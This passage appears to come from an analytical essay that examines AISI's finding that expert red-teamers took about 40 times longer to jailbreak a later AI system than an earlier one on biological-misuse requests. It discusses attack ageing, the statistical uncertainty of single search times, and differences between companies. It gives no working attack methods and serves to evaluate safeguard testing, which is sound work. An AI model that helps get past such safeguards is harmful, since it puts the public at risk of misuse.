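This measure ages less than a fixed set of attacks. AISI's experts could keep searching until they found an attack that worked on the system they were testing, so the later system's developer could not do well just by blocking a known list. The experts had probably also learned more by the time they tested the later system, which would make 40-fold an underestimate.

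Ageing can still affect the result. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to invent a method, so the experts may have used one they already knew. If the later system's developer had blocked all the methods they knew, the 7 hours would include the time needed to find a new one. An attacker who learned that new method from someone else would not need those hours. To complete the crossed design, AISI would have to ask its experts to attack the older system from scratch, with known methods ruled out for both systems, and then try the newly found jailbreak on the older system.

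Search times also vary a lot by luck. Suppose each figure comes from a single search and the experts have the same chance of success in every minute. If two systems take equally long to breach on average, the chance that the second search lasts at least r times as long as the first is:

P(second time ÷ first time ≥ r) = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

For 7 hours against 10 minutes, r is 42 and the probability is 1 in 43, or about 2%. The later system is probably harder to breach, but the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 1,600. Five searches on each system with the same averages would narrow the range to about 11 to 156.

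The comparison also covers only two systems in one area, biological misuse. AISI describes them as two models released six months apart, but they may not be successive models from the same developer. In his talk on AISI's testing, Davies said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours. Part of the 40-fold difference could therefore be a difference between companies.

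AISI limits the claim to certain models and certain categories of harmful request. Davies notes that companies have focused on a subset of misuse requests, so a model that looks robust in its system card may still produce toxic text. A bank worried about fraud should not assume that its chatbot has become 40 times harder to misuse. It would need to test both generations of the model it plans to use, measuring how long experts take to get answers to its own fraud requests.
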